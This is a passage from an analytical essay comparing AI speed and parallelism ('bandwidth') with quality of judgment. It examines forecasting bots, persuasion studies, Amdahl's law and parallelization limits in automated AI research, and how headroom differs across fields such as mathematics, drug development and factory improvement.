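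This weakens the third step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An election forecast needs no fast reactions, but fast reading still helps, because a forecaster with a deadline can't check everything. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may still be right, since a team can divide the reading. The machine's advantage is greatest when there are too many questions to give each one a team. Hardly anyone would pay a human team to spend weeks forecasting whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. When Alexander asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch, it cited 212 sources and answered in five minutes for $8. It put the chance at 7%, compared with 8.8% from Preseen's system and 5–10% from a human superforecaster.

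Estimates of how much this extra work adds to accuracy are rough. A forecasting bot is usually a general model plus a scaffold, software that directs its searches, starts sub-agents and combines their results. Alexander cites a Metaculus finding that good scaffolds add about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. At the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, that is about eight points on Metaculus's scale. He estimated in July that the best bots were at about 31 points and the top professionals at 36, so without scaffolds the gap would have been about 13 points instead of 5. The nine-month figure was about nine months old, and several people in the field told him it was too low. It also covers reading, averaging and better instructions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

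The Brier formula shows what averaging can do. Suppose every run of a model on a question has a shared error b, and each run also has an independent random error with variance v. The expected avoidable error of the average of n runs is

b² + v/n.

If the shared error is 0.05 and the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, a single run has an avoidable error of 0.025. Averaging ten runs cuts this to about 0.005. A thousand runs would reduce it only to about 0.0025, because averaging can't remove an error that every run makes.

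Adding weaker forecasters can make the average worse. In the summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the top ten's −0.26, so choosing good bots evidently mattered much more than including many.

Earning money from forecasts depends even more on bandwidth. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A skilled person might need hours to find and analyse one badly priced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. His profits are therefore weak evidence that the AI forecasts any single event better than a top human.

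### Persuasion with something to lose

Many persuasion experiments measure only whether people changed their minds. In one from 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it had personal details about its opponent. People risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the result is little evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about people acting against their own interests.

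Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study that came a little closer, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of its tests only measured whether participants believed a claim after talking to a model. Others had a small cost, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity of their own accord, which is fair, since someone who donates £20 may be glad to have done so.

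In a suitable test, people who give in must end up clearly worse off. For example, researchers could pay participants for correct answers to a quiz while a persuader argues for the wrong ones. For comparison, they would also need skilled human persuaders with the same information and time. News reports have linked several suicides to long conversations with chatbots. These cases are seriously concerning, but we can't tell from them how far the chatbot was responsible or whether a person could have had the same influence.

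Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about persuasive skill, and AI could still do far more harm than any human persuader, because a machine can keep talking for months without getting tired and can talk to a million people at once. Suppose a human fraudster persuades 5% of 100 people and a machine persuades 1% of a million. The machine is much less persuasive in each conversation, but it gets 10,000 victims and the human gets 5.

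### Is the ceiling at the human level?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but finds no reason why the limit should be at the current human level. People evolved on the savannah, where they didn't need to make accurate probabilistic forecasts. Forecasting has also kept improving. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters available. Tetlock's superforecasters later did better, and teams of forecasters and better ways of combining predictions brought further gains. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the current best for the limit.

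This is a good argument against assuming that people have reached the limit, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains, and each improvement has used up some of it. Alexander and his colleagues concede that there may not be much left in forecasting. A year later, in his July post, Alexander wrote that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others and hadn't found a decisive refutation. He expected a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research if AI levels off at the standard of the best people.

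AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* agrees that forecasting is close to its limit but rejects it as a test of how far AI can surpass people in other fields. In a study the author worked on, prediction markets for American football, baseball and box office revenue were barely more accurate than polls or very simple statistical models. If most events are about as unpredictable as next month's weather, a far more intelligent forecaster would be only slightly more accurate. The author expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting but wildly superhuman at most other things, as it has in chess. He compares the forecasting test to checking whether AI can beat people at a children's game of pure luck.

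The newsletter has the stronger argument here. A plateau in forecasting would show that chance limits forecasts, but mathematics has no such limit, and diagnosis may have a very different one. If AI forecast much better than the best human teams, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they themselves chose forecasting as a field where people were near the limit.

Chess experts have badly misjudged how well computers would play. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won only 4–2, and he lost the rematch the following year. Kasparov then promoted contests in which people and computers played as a team, and argued for many years that such teams were stronger than a computer alone, but by about 2013 the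 human partner had become useless.

The end of these mixed teams matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. In that comparison, people who know when to defer to the machine will always at least tie with it, but by then the machine may be supplying all the judgment. Chess is a poor guide to the noise ceiling, though, because it involves no chance. The sceptics were wrong about how quickly chess programs would improve, but that doesn't show how predictable elections are.

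By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on a different argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they and Bommasani call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. This argument doesn't require human judgment to be near any limit, so it could be right even if AI became far better than people at forecasting.

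Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Forecasting is closer to the easily checked tasks, because every question eventually gets an answer and a developer can score a new system on thousands of them. Nobody can score a thousand plans for reorganising a hospital that way, so matching superforecasters is weak evidence that AI would plan the reorganisation as well as an experienced manager.

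## How should the split enter a forecast of headroom?

A forecaster who wants to carry a result from one field into another has to know which features of the original field produced it. The evidence from games, trading, security and research suggests five questions to ask about any field:

1. Does being first pay?
2. How many useful attempts can run at once?
3. Is there a verifier?
4. How much of the work has to wait for people or the physical world?
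5. How far are the best experts from the noise ceiling?

Questions 1 to 4 are about bandwidth headroom, which is how much more a system could achieve by acting sooner, faster or in more places. Question 5 is about judgment headroom, which is how much it could gain by choosing better. Extra thinking time belongs with question 5 because it improves the choice.

Being first helps when only one competitor can win, as in a latency race, or when the opportunity will soon close, as when a company is about to install a fix. Parallel attempts help only while they differ and a verifier can pick out the good ones. People who work in a field can usually tell quickly whether these conditions hold. The share of work that has to wait is harder to estimate, and small errors in it matter a lot.

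### Amdahl's law

The formula applied earlier to the espionage campaign is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. It comes from adding up time. Suppose a job takes people one year. A machine does a share f of it s times as fast, so that part now takes f/s years. The remaining 1 − f takes as long as before. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

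With f = 0.9 and s = 50, the job takes 0.1 + 0.018 = 0.118 years, or about six weeks, so the speed-up is about 8.5. The machine's nine tenths takes about one week, and the other tenth takes about five.

| Share of the work accelerated | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

When a tenth of the work has to wait, replacing a machine that is 50 times as fast with an infinitely fast one raises the overall speed-up only from 8.5 to 10. Halving the waiting share with the original machine would raise it from 8.5 to 14.5. A forecaster should therefore usually put more effort into estimating the waiting share than the machine's speed.

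The law assumes that the machine goes through the same steps as people do, but a system with better judgment may need fewer of them. If it needs only 1/q as many rounds of work, the speed-up becomes

q / ((1 − f) + f/s).

With q = 2, the speedup rises from 8.5 to 17. This exceeds 1/(1 − f), the limit for an infinitely fast machine with ordinary judgment, because better choices can take a project further than speed alone.

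### Why extra workers stop helping

Parallel work also has a limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, starts from a difference between production and research. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one.

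Economists usually allow for this by making the rate of progress proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is less than 1. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Trammell finds the second figure implausible, because the formula implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast using today's tools. He proposes that the effective research input is either the number of researchers available or the number that current methods of dividing and combining work can use, whichever is smaller.

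The ceiling exists partly because experiments depend on earlier experiments. If a project has 20 promising lines of work, and each needs six one-week runs in sequence, 20 researchers can finish in six weeks. Twenty thousand researchers would do no better unless they found more lines worth trying or a way to shorten the runs.

The other reason is coordination. A million researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine them. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, since a new copy can start with everything the others have learned. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. Copies of one model also tend to share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

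The ceiling can rise as coordination tools improve, and in Trammell's model the effect on AI research depends on how fast it rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, it makes no difference to the usual forecasts of accelerating progress.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

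Hardly anyone has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and seeing at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work.

### AI 2027 and the choice of experiments

Forecasters have argued about these limits most thoroughly for AI research. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario and forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* summarises the forecast's median estimates. The middle column gives the time people would need to reach each milestone from the previous one without AI help or additional computing power.

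| Milestone | Time for people alone | Speed of research once reached |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | | 5 times normal |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence at all cognitive tasks | 95 years | 2,000 times |

*Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* objects that AI development involves many kinds of work besides experiments, such as collecting data and designing tests, and that some of them will be hard to automate. In its example with 200 activities, if AI barely helps with ten of them, and those ten make up at least 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

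A speedup limit of 100 would change the AI 2027 timetable only modestly. The last 95 years of work take under five months at 250 times normal speed and just under a year at 100 times. But if 10% of the work could not be automated, they would take at least nine and a half years. The objection is therefore serious only if a fairly large share of the work cannot be automated.

AI 2027 anticipated the objection and replied that AI could also improve judgment about which experiments to run. If researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI doesn't speed up that half, Amdahl's law limits research to at most twice its original speed. But if AI also chose much better experiments, the same amount of implementation would produce more progress (q greater than 1 in the extended formula), and the speed-up could exceed two.

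The post replied that progress is not simply the quantity of experiments multiplied by their quality, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire late. Its author later gave up the Amdahl objection for a different reason. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he accepts that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant ability, so by definition a "superhuman AI researcher" has no remaining 1% of the work that it can't do. This answers the objection logically but makes the milestones harder to reach. He then questioned how long reaching them would take and whether fixed supplies of computing power and data could support such speeds.

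People close to the subject disagree about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One respondent quoted in the *Updates* post guessed that the median employee of an AI company uses computing power a tenth as effectively as the best one. An AI that exceeded the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would be 10² = 100 times as effective as that employee.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) found less agreement among five current and former researchers at leading AI companies, interviewed in March 2024. One said many people already choose experiments very well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, which would leave a lot to gain from picking them more often.

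The interviewers asked the researchers to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expected AI progress to go only about 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would still need computing power. If all the extra labour counted as speed (s = 900), Amdahl's law would give those speed-ups for waiting shares of about 50% and 5%. Five people recruited through the interviewers' contacts are too few to narrow this wide range.

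### A slower company and a faster one

Another way to estimate the effect of faster staff is to imagine slower staff. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three hypothetical companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
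| Quality of staff | nobody above the median | as at a leading AI company | all among the best |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff, and they in effect work 50 times more slowly. AutomatedCorp is run by AI researchers who match the best person and think 50 times as fast. Part of that 50 comes from longer hours, because AI systems can work around the clock, about three times as many hours as people.

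Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if slower, fewer and weaker staff would slow a company down that much, faster, more numerous and better staff should speed it up by at least a similar amount. They estimate AutomatedCorp's speed-up at 10 times or more, with a best guess of 20.

They discuss several reasons why the loss and the gain might not match:

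- **Parallel work has diminishing returns.** To allow for this, they cut SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but raise AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. With an exponent of 0.7 below the normal size and 0.3 above it, the two changes are worth about the same, since 5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2.
- **A week is too short for people to start anything.** They accept that this exaggerates SlowCorp's handicap, and suggest giving it two weeks.
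- **The few best researchers may matter most.** SlowCorp loses them, while AutomatedCorp mostly gains more people like them. A fairer comparison would give AutomatedCorp some researchers better than any human.
- **Companies may already balance staff against computing power.** A farm with a hundredth of its water loses most of its wheat, but a hundred times the water hardly helps. They reply that computing power for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, so today's balance is unlikely to be special.

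Their more general reply is to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people but have the same computers. The aliens could argue in the same way that faster researchers would add little, and they would be wrong, because human companies do much better. Without specific evidence about where extra speed stops helping, people should take seriously that they may be in the aliens' position.

Amdahl's law suggests what that evidence could look like. If NormalCorp spends 10% of its time waiting for experiments, staff who are 50 times slower make a project take 0.1 + 0.9 × 50 = 45 times as long, while staff who are 50 times faster finish it only 8.5 times as fast. Waiting would take up only about 0.2% of the aliens' time, compared with 10% at NormalCorp, so they would also notice a difference. A company can therefore learn something about its own position by measuring what share of their time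 its researchers spend waiting.

But this calculation assumes that the experiments stay the same. Faster researchers could think more about each experiment and run fewer or smaller ones. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far judgment can make up for limited computing power. Comparing the three companies helps people notice what they believe about that more than it settles the question.

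### Experiment choice in the later model

The AI Futures Project's newer model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), explicitly separates the two skills. In the model, automated coding lets a research project run experiments faster, while better "research taste" improves its research directions, its choice of experiments and what it learns from them. Automated coding helps less as computing power for experiments runs short. The fastest scenarios therefore usually depend on taste improving fast enough to sustain acceleration by itself, which the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity".

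In the model's median case, if taste alone were improving, each doubling of the AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In the earlier AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 13 years under the model and 19 months under AI 2027. The uncertainty is large, and successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

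*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves the estimates in both directions. Lifland now estimates that the top researcher gets 4 times as much from each experiment as the median one, up from 3.7. This is still well below the factor of ten in the earlier discussion, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. With the new figure, an AI twice as far above the median as the top researcher would get 4² = 16 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, instead of 100 times. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI taste improves, after preliminary tests put Claude Opus 5 level with experts. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 did better than experts. But the model now includes the time needed to retrain an AI system before it can benefit from a better algorithm. This waiting step makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

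Splitting the work this way adds parts to a model, and a model with more parts can be more sensitive to its assumptions. For that reason, METR, which evaluates AI models, treats coding and research taste as one skill in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That parameter concerned the growth of task lengths, not taste, and the later update relies on it less. Treating the two as one skill is reasonable for forecasting a single date in a single field, but less suitable for extending the forecast to another field, where coding may hardly matter.

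### Why bandwidth and judgment grow at different rates

Bandwidth grows with the computing power that companies install. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) combines chip sales with a measure of how well each chip runs AI models, and finds that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

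*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of today's most capable agents to supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion copies of the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, matching the hours of 8 billion employees. An operator can therefore get many times the bandwidth by accepting a weaker model. Li and Bye also say that nobody knows whether there will be enough demand for so many agents.

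Judgment improves mainly with the quality of the model. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Ten times the hardware can run ten times as many agents, but the AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training computation adds only a fixed number of points to this index. Better algorithms also raise the score, so judgment can still improve quickly. How much a higher score helps in a given field depends on how close people already are to the noise ceiling.

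Suppose agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year and each year's models halved the avoidable error in some forecast. After three years there would be 97 times as many agents, and an eighth of the avoidable error would remain. Another three years would multiply the number of agents by 97 again but could remove at most that remaining eighth.

Growth in execution bandwidth or judgment alone may not be enough to sustain rapid progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with separate terms for how many automated researchers a company can run and how capable they are. If only their number grows, the people doing the tasks that aren't automated become the bottleneck. Growth in capability alone leaves the number of researchers fixed, and in this kind of model a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth as ideas get harder to find.

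### Two contrasting fields

Pure mathematics is close to the best case for a fast machine. In a reply to the Amdahl post, Greenblatt imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running at 1,000 times human speed, and expected the field to progress more than 1,000 times as fast. We can use the five questions to work out what that would require.

1. Being first earns credit, but a theorem is as true if someone proves it a year later.
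2. Thousands of attempts can run at once on different problems. On a single problem there may be only a few dozen promising approaches, and some proofs need many steps in sequence.
3. Lean can check a proof, but nothing comparable can check whether a theory is worth developing.
4. Very little of the work has to wait, though the share still matters. If 0.1% of it waits, a machine 1,000 times as fast speeds the whole up only 500 times.
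5. There is no noise ceiling, and AI has already settled problems that defeated people for decades.

Both kinds of headroom are therefore large for finding proofs. A forecaster should expect AI's lead there to keep growing, but be much less sure about its lead in deciding which mathematics is important.

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce each robot faster or more cheaply. He notes that no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

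1. A cheaper robot may win customers, but a lead of hours is worth nothing.
2. The factory can test only about as many changes at once as it has production lines. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* makes the related point that software copies almost instantly, while each robot has to come out of a real factory.
3. Output and cost are reliable verifiers, but each check is slow and expensive.
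4. Most of the work waits for the production line.
5. Nobody knows how close the engineers are to the best possible factory.

Suppose improving the factory takes six rounds of ten days each, or 60 days in total. In each round, the engineers think for four days, then spend six days rebuilding and running the line. Replacing the engineers with an AI that thinks 50 times as fast but no better cuts the project to about 36 days. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't cut it much further, because the work on the line would still take six days per round. If the AI also chooses changes so well that it needs only three rounds, the project takes about 18 days.

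An accurate simulator of the line could change the answers to questions 2 to 4, because engineers could then test many changes without making them in the factory. If it cut the physical part of each round from six days to one and took negligible time to run, three rounds would take just over three days. One of Forethought's interviewees similarly thought that in robotics and fusion research, where real-world data arrive slowly, the best use of abundant AI labour might be to build laboratories that give faster feedback. A ten-year forecast should therefore allow for a field's answers to change.

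### Other fields

The entries in this table are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections, not measurements.

| Field | Does being first pay? | Useful attempts at once | Verifier | Work that must wait | Judgment headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency trading | Yes, by microseconds | Few per race | Immediate | Almost none | Almost none |
| Share-price forecasts over months | Yes, as rivals erode the edge | Many, but correlated | Slow and noisy | Little | Some, hard to measure |
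| Finding software flaws | Yes, before an attacker does | Thousands | Very good for memory errors | Mostly repairs | Large |
| Pure mathematics | Mainly for credit | Thousands | Excellent for proofs | Very little | Large |
| AI research | Yes, between companies | As many as computing allows | Good for some problems | Training and experiments | Disputed |
| Election forecasts | Little, except in betting | Averaging soon stops helping | Reliable but late | Little before the forecast | Probably small |
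| Diagnosis | In emergencies | Few per patient | Often slow | Tests and treatment | Large over generalists, unknown over specialist teams |
| Drug development | Yes, by months or years | As many as trials allow | Very slow | Most of it | Unknown, possibly large |
| Factory improvement | Somewhat | Few | Reliable but slow | Most of it | Unknown |

Adding more agents would soon stop helping in both election forecasting and drug development, but the forecasts of headroom for the two fields should differ. A much better model might barely improve an election forecast, but it could save years in drug development by picking a compound that works.

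### Two errors to avoid

One error is to assume that an advantage from speed will carry over to a field where most of the time is spent waiting. Suppose an AI system writes software 50 times as fast as an expert, and a forecaster expects drugs to arrive 50 times as fast too. If a drug takes ten years to develop, and eight of those years go to trials and other steps that can't be sped up, the system cuts the total only to about eight years. Better judgment could help much more. If one compound in ten now succeeds, and choosing compounds better raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs.

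The opposite error is to attribute a lead in judgment to speed because the machine is also fast. Suppose a machine makes 100 attempts at a problem and succeeds 10% of the time, while an expert makes 10 attempts and succeeds 5% of the time. The machine averages 10 successes and the expert 0.5, a twentyfold gap that comes mostly from the tenfold difference in attempts. In a field where each side gets only ten attempts, the machine would still average twice as many successes, but a forecaster who attributed the whole gap to speed would expect it to lose its lead.

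Success per attempt is therefore worth recording even when the buyer cares about the total. The thinking time behind each attempt is also worth recording, because the new field may allow less of it. The Quake agents kept winning with delayed reactions, which shows that a machine's obvious speed can be a misleading explanation for its success.
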